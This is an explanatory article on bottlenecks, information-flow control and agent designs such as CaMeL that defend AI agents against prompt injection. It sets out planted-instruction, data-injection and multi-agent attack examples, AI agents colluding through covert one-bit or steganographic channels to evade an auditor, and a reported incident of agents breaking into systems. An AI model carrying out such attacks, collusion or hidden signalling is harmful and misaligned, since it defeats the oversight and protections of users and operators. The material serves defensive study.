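# Narrow intermediate representations as a safety and control technique for AI systems

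## What a bottleneck is and how to measure how much passes through it

A narrow intermediate representation is a small or restricted message that one part of an AI system must use to pass information to another part. It can be a yes or no, a choice from a short list, a number, a hint with a length limit, or plain text where the system could have used raw internal data. A bottleneck is the point where information has to take this form. Designers add bottlenecks for safety because a small message limits what an attacker can send through it, and people can check a message they can read. The restriction also discards information that the system could have used, so it usually makes the system less capable.

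Suppose an AI assistant can read a household's email and send money from its bank account. The user has told it to pay bills for work the household booked. A stranger emails, claiming to be the plumber who came on Tuesday and asking for payment. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Other software lets the model call tools, such as a mail search or a bank transfer, look at the results and choose the next step. Engineers call the model and this software together an agent. Before acting, the model often writes out its working in ordinary language, which is called its chain of thought.

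In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent will read, hoping to take over its behaviour. This can work because the model reads the data in the same stream of text as the user's instructions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise project emails and send the summary to a manager, while a malicious email in the inbox tells the agent to send the user's top message to an outside address. Filters and extra training may catch such an email, but neither is guaranteed to.

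A designer can split the assistant into a quarantined model, which reads the email but has no tools, and a privileged model, which can pay but never sees the email. The handoff, or message passed from the first to the second, is only a yes or no answer to whether the email asks for payment for Tuesday's job, however many instructions the stranger writes. The account number and price come from the household's own booking record.

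### Capacity

The capacity of a bottleneck is the most information it can carry per use, measured in bits. A message with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, which is the number of yes/no questions needed to single out one value.

| Handoff | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One choice from eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| One byte | 256 | 8 bits |
| A sum from £0.00 to £9,999.99 | 1,000,000 | just under 20 bits |
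| 200 characters, letters and spaces only | 27²⁰⁰ | about 951 bits |

The limit applies to each use, so the total grows with the number of uses. If a privileged model can query the quarantined model twenty times and gets a yes/no answer each time, it can receive up to 20 bits, enough to identify one item among more than a million.

For a system without randomness, the capacity is exactly log₂ N, where N is the number of different outputs the receiver could see. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) proves this for systems with several rounds of exchange. For a system with randomness, the capacity is log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x), where max_x p(y|x) is the probability of output y given the input x that makes it most likely. Each of the N terms in the sum is at most 1, so the capacity is still at most log₂ N.

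This kind of capacity describes a worst case. The older measure, mutual information, gives the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, which can understate the risk. Mestel repeats an example of a system that leaks a whole secret one time in eight. If the secret is a 64-bit key, the average leak is only 8 bits. Smith proposed in 2009 to measure instead the probability that an adversary guesses the secret correctly in one try. By that measure the system leaks about 61 bits, because the chance of a correct guess rises from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to roughly 1 in 2³. Counting the possible messages avoids understating the leak, because log₂ N, where N is the number of possible messages, is an upper bound on both measures.

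### Nothing downstream can know more

Call the email X, the yes or no Y, and whatever the privileged model does next Z. If the email can affect Z only through Y, the data processing inequality holds:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ log₂ N

Here I stands for mutual information. The formula means that nothing computed after the bottleneck can contain more information about the input than the bottleneck let through. Even if the privileged model is far more capable than the quarantined one and runs for an hour, it cannot reconstruct the stranger's ten pages from a single "yes".

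The inequality applies only when its "only through" condition holds. If the quarantined model answers some emails faster than others and the privileged model can observe the difference, timing is a side channel, an unintended carrier of information. Other side channels include message length, the number of steps taken, error codes and any folder that both models can write to. A designer who counts two possible answers but forgets the shared folder will underestimate how much information can pass between the models. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents communicated over shared channels while they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

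Without a bottleneck, a cautious system has to treat everything that risky data has touched as risky too. Information-flow control does this by attaching a label such as "secret" or "untrusted" to data and passing the label on to whatever the data influences. A policy then blocks risky actions by anything that carries the label. Gregory and colleagues simulated how labels spread in groups of five agents working through tasks of 20 tool calls, without using a language model. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, the share of calls that ended up under the sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher than with ideal wiring if all messages ran through a central coordinator, and about 3 points higher if the agents were connected in a ring. Labels still spread with ideal wiring, and the researchers conclude that systems also need some safe way of removing them. A bottleneck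 of known capacity could be one such way, because a designer who knows that one bit of the email got through can decide whether one bit is acceptable. Costa and colleagues build on this idea with typed values, such as yes/no answers.

### Three different jobs

People propose bottlenecks for three purposes, and a design that serves one of them may do nothing for the others.

One purpose of a bottleneck is to limit how much an attacker can say. This depends only on the number of possible messages, so nobody needs to understand them. The yes/no handoff in the email assistant serves this purpose.

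Another aim is to make what passes readable, so that a person or a monitoring program can tell what one component told the next. A plain-language summary of the plumber's email would help a human reviewer a good deal, but it would also let the stranger's wording, and perhaps instructions, reach the model that can pay.

Bottlenecks can also force a model's reasoning through written text that someone can check. The check is useful only if each reasoning step passes its results to the next through that text. If the model instead makes its decision in its internal activations and writes an explanation afterwards, the explanation may be readable even though the decision never passed through it.

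A narrow code can still be unreadable. An 8-bit code has only 256 values, but a reviewer who sees 10110010 without a codebook can't tell what it means. Language models can produce such codes without anyone designing them. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language-model agents played one-shot games such as the prisoner's dilemma and could covertly send each other number symbols. In the games where players had most reason to worry about each other's choice, the agents settled on a few symbols, forming what the paper calls "compact but opaque signalling conventions". A decimal digit carries at most 3.3 bits, but an outsider could not tell what the digits meant.

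Readable text can still be a wide channel. A thousand-word essay on the history of plumbing is easy to follow, but its writer made hundreds of choices between equally natural words. If only 100 of those were free choices between two options, the essay could carry 100 bits that its ordinary meaning does not show. Steganography, hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary, uses such choices. Some designs therefore have a second model paraphrase the text before it moves on.

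### The confinement problem

Computer security researchers faced the same problem half a century ago. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, a service, on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program does not pass the data to the service's owner. Blocking access to files and messages is not enough, because the owner must still receive a bill, and the service can encode the data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's format would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate the leak, he proposed that the customer compute the bill and the service accept or refuse it, much as with a purchase order.

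Lampson also described covert channels, which are paths that nobody intended for communication. For example, a service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can detect the slowdown. Total isolation would close these channels, but Lampson called it impractical because a confined program could not call any other program, including the operating system. Forcing the program's visible effects to match the customer's specification would also work, but it could take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit the channels' capacity.

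*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the evaluation criteria that the US Department of Defense first published in 1983, sets numerical thresholds for leaks. It classifies a covert channel's rate as "high" above 100 bits per second, because many terminals of the day ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to audit the use of any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second. It tolerates some leaks because reducing the rate further often slows the machine for legitimate users.

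A decade later, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) described how to estimate such rates. The analyst assumes the best conditions for the leak, with no noise and nobody else using the machine, and times the fastest operations that could carry a signal. The analyst then counts how many different messages fit into a period t. The logarithm of that number, divided by t, approaches the capacity per second as t grows. On one IBM machine, the estimate was 47.63 bits per second for a channel through a shared file table and 0.512 for a channel through directories. Engineers can lower such rates by adding delays or random noise. One scheme, which made the clock that programs could see less precise, reduced system performance by 5 to 6%.

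Gligor was sceptical of setting a single threshold for all systems. A system that handles 10,000 satellite images could tolerate a channel of 10,000 bits per second, since a leaker would need over an hour to leak 0.2% of the images. A system that issues 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session, could not tolerate even 0.1 bits per second, because a whole key would leak in under 11 minutes. He suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system. Auditors may be able to tell from records that somebody used a channel, but they generally cannot tell what it carried, because a leaker can encrypt the data first.

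Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, took the objection to its extreme with a channel whose capacity per unit of time is zero. Its first bit takes 1 tick, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate n / (2ⁿ − 1) approaches zero, yet the channel delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. They wanted designers to also consider how long a damaging message is, how accurately it must arrive and how soon. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small fixed leak can ruin from systems that fail only under a fast, continuous one. Bits per use, the measure suited to AI handoffs, would have given the right answer of 4 for the Moskowitz and Kang channel, but it doesn't show whether 4 bits are dangerous.

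Most of this work concerned secrets getting out, whereas the risk for the email assistant is influence getting in. The same arithmetic applies to both. *Quantification of integrity* (2014) defines "contamination" as the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, and treats it as leakage in the opposite direction. Gligor had already described a case very similar to the plumber's, in which an accounts program takes covert input from an insufficiently trusted user and prints cheques it should not.

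### Can one bit do great harm?

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that capping a channel's capacity can fail to limit harm when the communicating parties are capable AI agents. It returns to Lampson's bill and makes the service and its owner strategic, meaning that each can reason about how the other will interpret a message. Both know enough about the world to work out which single fact about the customer would do her the most damage, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan. Each can expect the other to pick that fact, so they don't have to use the channel to agree on it, and the bill only has to carry a yes or no. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer that fact to a random fragment of her file.

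Limits on leakage stay true under this argument; what fails is the step from a small leak to a small harm. Schroeder de Witt lists three conditions, any one of which repairs the step:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the parties lack the common ground to settle on a harmful fact;
- the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, that is, below the average number of bits needed to convey it.

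The last of these is harder to meet than it looks. A yes/no fact with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, but whether a person has a condition that affects one in a hundred people has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits. Limiting a channel to less than that is close to removing it.

The Miracle Theorem, a result from the mathematics of leakage, limits how much a channel can help an adversary. If the adversary's success is scored on any scale from 0 to 1, a channel with a capacity of k bits can multiply the expected score by at most 2ᵏ, so one bit can at most double it. How much that helps depends on the adversary's chance of success without the channel. An adversary guessing a 64-bit key starts with a chance of 1 in 2⁶⁴, and doubling that makes almost no difference. But an adversary who starts with even odds of guessing whether the customer will default could become certain with one bit.

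The number of times a leak doubles an adversary's chance of success is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues consider 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals one user's password. An adversary who needs the entire list sees the chance of guessing it rise from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. If the adversary needs only one account, any one, the chance rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. The chance of success increases by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 10 bits, in both cases.

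The theorem is even less reassuring when a failed attempt carries a penalty for the adversary. Suppose two agents could steal £1 million on a day without an auditor but would lose as much on a day with one, and the auditor is present nine days in ten. If they act without knowing whether the auditor is present, they lose £800,000 on average, so they don't act and gain nothing. One reliable bit a day indicating whether the auditor is present makes the plan worth £100,000 a day on average. This increase can't be expressed as a multiple of the original gain, because that gain was zero. The bit conveys only whether the auditor is present, so the agents must already have the plan, the access and a shared reading of the signal.

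That requirement distinguishes the colluding agents from the email assistant. The stranger is strategic and may well trick the quarantined model into a false "yes", but the privileged model has no agreement with the stranger and interprets "yes" as the designer defined it. If everything else is fixed, N possible messages can lead to at most N courses of action, and a designer can examine all of them when N is small. Strategic confinement becomes a concern when the receiving model may give the message its own meaning, which seems most plausible when both sides run copies of the same model.

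Evidence that today's agents can do this is thin. Schroeder de Witt offers a conceptual argument and no experiment. He cites studies in which language models converge on the same obvious answer in coordination games. He also cites preliminary work suggesting that separate agents need shared material, repeated contact and common knowledge before their signalling schemes match. None of these studies demonstrates large harm through one bit. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, agents that could use 16 symbols spread their choices more widely than agents with ten, and their signals had a weaker effect on play, so the extra capacity did not improve coordination. Schroeder de Witt also concedes that ordinary capacity limits still work where the harm is spread over many bits, as with the satellite images.

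For the remaining cases, Schroeder de Witt wants a security argument to cover which joint actions are still possible given the remaining communication. The household has few such actions to consider if the bank tool pays only tradespeople in the booking record, at the booked price and once per job. A false yes then costs one plumber's bill. If the same yes lets the privileged model make any transfer, the household could lose everything in the account, even though the handoff still carries only one bit.

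## Agents limited to fixed actions or a fixed plan

A bank tool that pays only booked tradespeople protects the household because it limits what the assistant can do, whatever a stranger writes to the assistant. The strictest agent designs apply the same kind of limit to the choice of actions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They accept that such an agent cannot do arbitrary tasks. If untrusted data can lead to only one sequence of actions, its influence on that sequence is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

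### A fixed list of actions

The simplest design is the action selector, in which a language model translates each request into one of several actions that the developers defined beforehand and never sees the action's results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or refer the customer to the page for changing a password or payment details. Instructions that an attacker plants in the order data have no effect on the model, because it doesn't read that data. It does read the customer's message, so an attacker who tricks a customer into pasting malicious text may still trigger an action, but only one from the list.

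The drawback is that developers have to anticipate every request. Suppose an assistant sorts files, for instance by moving all tax documents into one folder. If it can only choose from hard-coded commands, it is immune to instructions inside the files, but it loses most of its ability to search by meaning, which was the reason for using a language model.

### A plan made before reading

A plan-then-execute agent chooses its own sequence of actions but must commit to it before reading any untrusted data. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", it plans two tool calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email the result to John Doe's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both. The entry can still change the text of the email, which comes from the calendar.

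Security researchers call this protection control-flow integrity. Control flow means which actions a program takes and in what order, while data flow means the movement of values, such as the email's text, through those actions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) recall in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the lasting fix was to set a query's structure before inserting the user's text.

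Fixing an agent's control flow in advance may not be enough if the planned tools are powerful. A file-sorting agent whose plan contains only "find" and "move" could still put sensitive files on a public network drive, because the untrusted files influence which files it finds and where it moves them.

A plan can also contain branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay it today, otherwise schedule the payment". Untrusted data can then determine which branch the agent takes. The planner wrote every path before the data was read, and a plan with ten yes/no branch points and no loops has at most 2¹⁰ paths, so the data contributes at most 10 bits to the sequence of actions.

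### Variables the planner cannot read

Many tasks, such as summarising, need a language model to work on the untrusted text itself. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting such tasks between a quarantined model and a privileged model. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes values between them.

If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name. It requests a summary of $VAR1, and the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to show $VAR2 to the user. Instructions in the email may corrupt the summary, but the privileged model, which can take actions, never receives the text of the email or the summary. Willison allowed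 an exception for answers that the controller can check against a fixed set of categories, which the privileged model may receive directly.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A corrupted summary could also persuade the user to copy private data into a malicious website.

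### How CaMeL tracks values

Another weakness of the Dual LLM pattern is that the quarantined model's answers can determine where data is sent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al.), a Google DeepMind paper from March 2025, addressed this with a system named CaMeL. Willison (2025) reproduces the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and explains that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes may get the quarantined model to return the attacker's own address. The privileged model would then send the document there without seeing the address.

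In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes, type=Email)
title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes, type=Text)
document = fetch_from_drive(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The model writes this program in a restricted version of Python, having seen only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the descriptions must specify the format of each tool's output, because the model writes code to handle output it hasn't seen. The quarantined model then fills in the address and the title, each in the type the program specifies.

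A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and, as in other information-flow control systems, attaches a tag to every value. The tag, called a capability in CaMeL, records where the value came from and who may read it. The address and the title inherit their tags from the notes, so both count as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. One possible policy allows a document to be sent only to people who may already read it, unless the user approves another recipient.

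Suppose the household, or Bob's colleague, uses that policy and an attacker can edit the notes:

| Attacker's change to the notes | Dual LLM pattern | CaMeL with this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to email every file to an outsider | The plan doesn't change | The plan doesn't change |
| Replaces Bob's address with the attacker's | The attacker gets the document | The interpreter stops and asks the user |
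| Replaces the title with another document that Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong document | Bob gets the wrong document |

A stricter policy could block any title that depends on the notes. That would stop the third attack, but also the honest request, since the title always comes from the notes.

The split also helps privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the privileged model then sees the request but not the notes.

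### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, in four simulated settings: an office workspace (email, calendar and files), Slack messaging, travel booking, and banking. To test security, the benchmark pairs these tasks with attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and plants instructions to carry out those goals in data the agent will read. The first version had 629 pairs, and later versions have more.

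Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without side effects from the attacker, and the attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Program code checks these outcomes by inspecting the simulated inbox or bank account after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

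In its designers' own evaluation, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The benchmark did count two attacks as successful, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document requested, which CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which triggered the benchmark's text-matching check.

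CaMeL also uses more tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for, than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

Researchers who re-ran CaMeL in 2026 confirmed its security but found much lower utility than originally reported. *Trident* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), which both propose rival defences, tested CaMeL on the whole benchmark. Garby and colleagues tested it on the banking tasks, with and without its policies.

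| Test | Model | Utility of the comparison system | Utility of CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's own evaluation | o3 | 84% (no defence) | 77% |
| *Trident* | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% (no defence) | 42.3% |
| *Trident* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% (no defence) | 46.4% |
| *SecureClaw* | one model, adapted code | 60.8% (SecureClaw) | 29.9% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% (CaMeL, policies off) | 37.5% |
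| Garby and colleagues, banking only | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% (CaMeL, policies off) | 37.5% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL with its policies on in any of the re-runs. The tests differ in their models, code and settings, so they don't show exactly why utility fell so far below 77%. In the banking tests, only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policies off, so the fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. Turning the policies on stopped the rest but also cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

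The fixed plan does so well partly because many of AgentDojo's attacks require actions that the user's task never involves. Garby and colleagues put 97 of the 144 banking pairs in this category. An attacker cannot trigger a transfer if the user asked only for a summary of recent spending, because the program contains no transfer.

### What still gets through

Attackers can plant false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks in AgentDojo's settings, where they succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence. CaMeL without policies reduced this only to 25.0%, because the quarantined model still extracted wrong values and the program used them as planned. Normal policies lowered the rate to 23.1%, and a strict mode that also tracks how data influences the program's choice of branch lowered it to 0%. According to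 the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real settings than for a benchmark. CaMeL's designers also acknowledge that users must write and maintain policies, and that people who see too many approval requests may start approving everything.

Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have mostly tested systems like CaMeL against fixed sets of attacks. Twelve earlier defences, which relied on filters, prompts or extra training, looked strong on such tests, but attackers who adapted to them beat most of them over 90% of the time. The objection is weaker against CaMeL's fixed plan, because the privileged model never reads the attacker's text. It applies fully to the quarantined model's answers, which an attacker can keep trying to corrupt.

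CaMeL can also leak secrets through side channels, some of which its designers demonstrated. If a secret value decides which branch a program takes, an outsider who sees the resulting action learns something about the secret, even if no message contains it. Secrets can also leak when a program fails and the privileged model tries again, since the failure can depend on secret data. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this leak, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues point out that blocking an attempt reveals one bit, so unlimited attempts could reveal a whole secret. They also found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter failed to pass on a tag.

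Their own agent, Randori, runs on a small programming language whose tracking they proved sound in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies. Two of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded, both in the task where the user tells the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file. Randori completes this many tasks partly because its planner may approve certain untrusted values before it has seen any data. Without that permission, the completion rate with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%, and the payment attack no longer worked.

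CaMeL can also fail in a different way when several agents using it work together. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent fetched information about job applicants from a database and told a second agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the second agent treated the coordinator's whole message, including text from the database, as a trusted request from its user. An instruction planted in that text made the second agent also email the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

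Multi-CaMeL splits each message that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so agents can pass untrusted values only as variables, which the receiving planner cannot read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

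Stronger models lost less utility. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two.

### When the data decides the next step

Better planning cannot help if the information needed for the plan is in the data. *Trident* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to handle the requests in a caterer's email, which the user's manager has forwarded. The email might call for a payment, a reply, a guest list or all of these. The planner has to read the email to determine which, and reading it exposes the planner to whatever an attacker has added. If the user's request is "do what Jane's email says", no policy can always distinguish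 the user's wishes from the attacker's, because the user has left the whole decision to the email's contents.

The privileged model can try to get round the problem by writing a very general program. When a banking task told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool. The program itself was fixed, but text in the file could now make it call any of those tools, and an attacker exploited this when the policies were off.

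Few of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to adapt its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts 6 that need a change of plan along the way, while *Trident*, using a broader definition, counts 20 whose next step depends on the data. A system that failed all 6 could still score 94%. *AgentDyn* therefore introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning and all include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, three of which completed 52% to 60% without a defence. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL either, but that security has little value if the agent can't do the tasks. On a separate set of 45 mostly data-dependent tasks from *Trident*, CaMeL completed 7% to 9%.

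One response is to plan for everything that might happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model never sees the screen, so it writes a program with many checks, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and a branch for each answer. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. About half of each plan was fallbacks the agent never used.

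Of 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved, the isolated version solved 31 with its first plan. It solved 62, or 57%, in at least one of five attempts, though a user would need a way to recognise which attempt worked. The isolated version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A variant that called the planner again at every step, without showing it the tool outputs, used 29.6 times as many.

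The extra branches also give an attacker more to choose from. Foerster and colleagues showed that false images on a web page could steer the agent down a branch that the planner had written for another purpose. For example, an advert that looked like a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it. They tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model for its opinion, but attacks got past both.

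*Trident* instead lets the planner revise its plan, but limits the information it receives. The planner gets only answers from a fixed range, such as yes or no, and signals that a step succeeded or failed. Ordinary software adds up the bits in both and caps the totals at β bits for answers and σ bits for signals, so an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) visible sequences of behaviour. A separate model writes the policies from the user's request and other trusted material, and never receives the untrusted data or the planner's proposals.

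With this design, agents completed 54% to 74% of the data-dependent tasks under attack, depending on the model, compared with 9% to 10% for CaMeL. Agents using the design asked the user for approval about once per task. At most 4.8% of the attacks succeeded if the user approved every request, and none did if the user rejected each request that showed the attacker's action. An AgentDojo run with GPT-4.1 cost about 12 cents on average with this design, 3.4 cents with CaMeL and 1.2 cents without a defence.

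The median run on the data-dependent tasks used 19 to 26 bits of answers and 5 to 10 bits of signals. Even 19 bits can distinguish more than half a million courses of action, so the count alone is weak evidence of safety. In the main tests, the researchers set the budgets too high to take effect, so the security came from hiding the text, enforcing the policies and asking the user. When they recalculated the results with each budget capped at 32 bits, attacks succeeded less often even with every request approved, but utility under attack fell by 5 to 15 percentage points.

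## Handoffs that carry only numbers, yes/no values and list choices

Some tasks require the privileged model to learn something about the untrusted data. An agent that fixes reported bugs, for example, has to know what is wrong and where, but the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL hide this from the privileged model. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (September 2025, revised May 2026), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues let some of the information through, but only as whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list that the developers have vetted.

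They argue that an injected command needs freely chosen text, which none of these types can hold. A number contains no words, and a yes/no value is equivalent to 0 or 1. A list choice contains words, but the developers wrote them, so the attacker can only select among phrases that somebody has already judged harmless.

One handoff may combine several such fields. The developers define the fields and their allowed values in a schema. The software that runs the quarantined model enforces the schema through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema whenever the model picks its next token. Information can flow freely from the privileged model to the quarantined one, because a hijacked quarantined model has no control over the agent's actions.

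Handoffs may also contain arrays, which are lists of values, but Jacob and colleagues keep these short to prevent what they call "decoding attacks". Five hundred numbers between 0 and 255 can spell out a 500-character message, and a capable privileged model might decode it. A single whole number with no upper limit carries the same risk, since any text can be written as one very long number. The protection therefore depends on the range of each field as well as its type.

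### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

The first of the paper's three test agents buys products from an online shop. It uses reviews to choose, but anyone can write one. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. That allows 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs per review, or about 6.9 bits, however long the review is.

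Ten reviews could carry 69 bits between them, but the agent reduces them to the median support score and the median relevance score. The median of a set of whole numbers from 0 to 10 can take 21 values, counting halves, so the two medians have at most 441 combinations, or about 8.8 bits. The agent also notes the number of reviews so it can be careful with a small sample. It still reads the rest of the product page as text, including the description, so this protects it from dishonest reviewers but not from dishonest sellers.

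The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of suggested times, each chosen from fixed one-hour slots. The test calendars covered 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. for seven days, or 63 slots, so one suggestion carries just under 6 bits and three carry just under 18. Details such as the location go into a variable that the privileged model cannot read. Another model, isolated from the quarantined one, writes the reply using the times the privileged model proposes.

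Bug fixing needs a much larger handoff. The quarantined model reads the bug report, explores its own copy of the code and fills in these fields:

- the type of bug, from a list of 52;
- the expected size of the fix, from a list of three;
- a list of relevant code regions, each with a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug".

In a project with 4,000 files of up to 1,000 lines, one region takes up to about 35 bits, and a handoff with five regions could carry about 180 bits. A planning model that sees only this handoff and a clean copy of the code then writes three plans. A quarantined judge, which has read the bug report, returns only the number of the best plan, adding at most 1.6 bits. The privileged model receives the handoff and the chosen plan, and writes the fix on another clean copy.

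Jacob and colleagues compared each agent with an undefended version. The shopping test used 500 requests in WebShop, a simulated shop, with reviews written by GPT-4o. The scheduling test used 100 pairs of simulated people, and the bug-fixing test used 180 real bug reports from open-source projects.

| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
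|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attacks tried to steer the shopping agent away from the right product, extract private calendar entries and make the bug-fixing agent create an unrelated file. Each test used only one fixed attack text, so the zero success rates are weaker evidence of security than the design itself. Like CaMeL's, the design keeps the attacker's words from the privileged model.

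The defence did not measurably reduce performance in the first two cases, where a few scores or time slots contain most of what the agent needs. The bug fixer, however, succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the handoff leaving out the explanations in real bug reports. For example, if a report explains that a date function should return an empty value when it receives an empty string, the handoff can identify the right lines and select "missing or incorrect return value", but it has no field for what the function should return. Designing the schema also took considerable testing on a separate set of bugs, and the researchers suggest automating that work.

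### One bit inside an information-flow system

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent that labels data as trusted or untrusted. FIDES adds a type to each label and ranks the types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no values to list choices to free text. A policy can then let an untrusted yes/no answer influence an important action but block untrusted text from doing so.

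Suppose a user asks FIDES to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner reads the answer. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the details into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. The yes/no answer controls only whether the agent creates an event, so a malicious email could still give the event a false time. For requests with more possible outcomes, the quarantined model can choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

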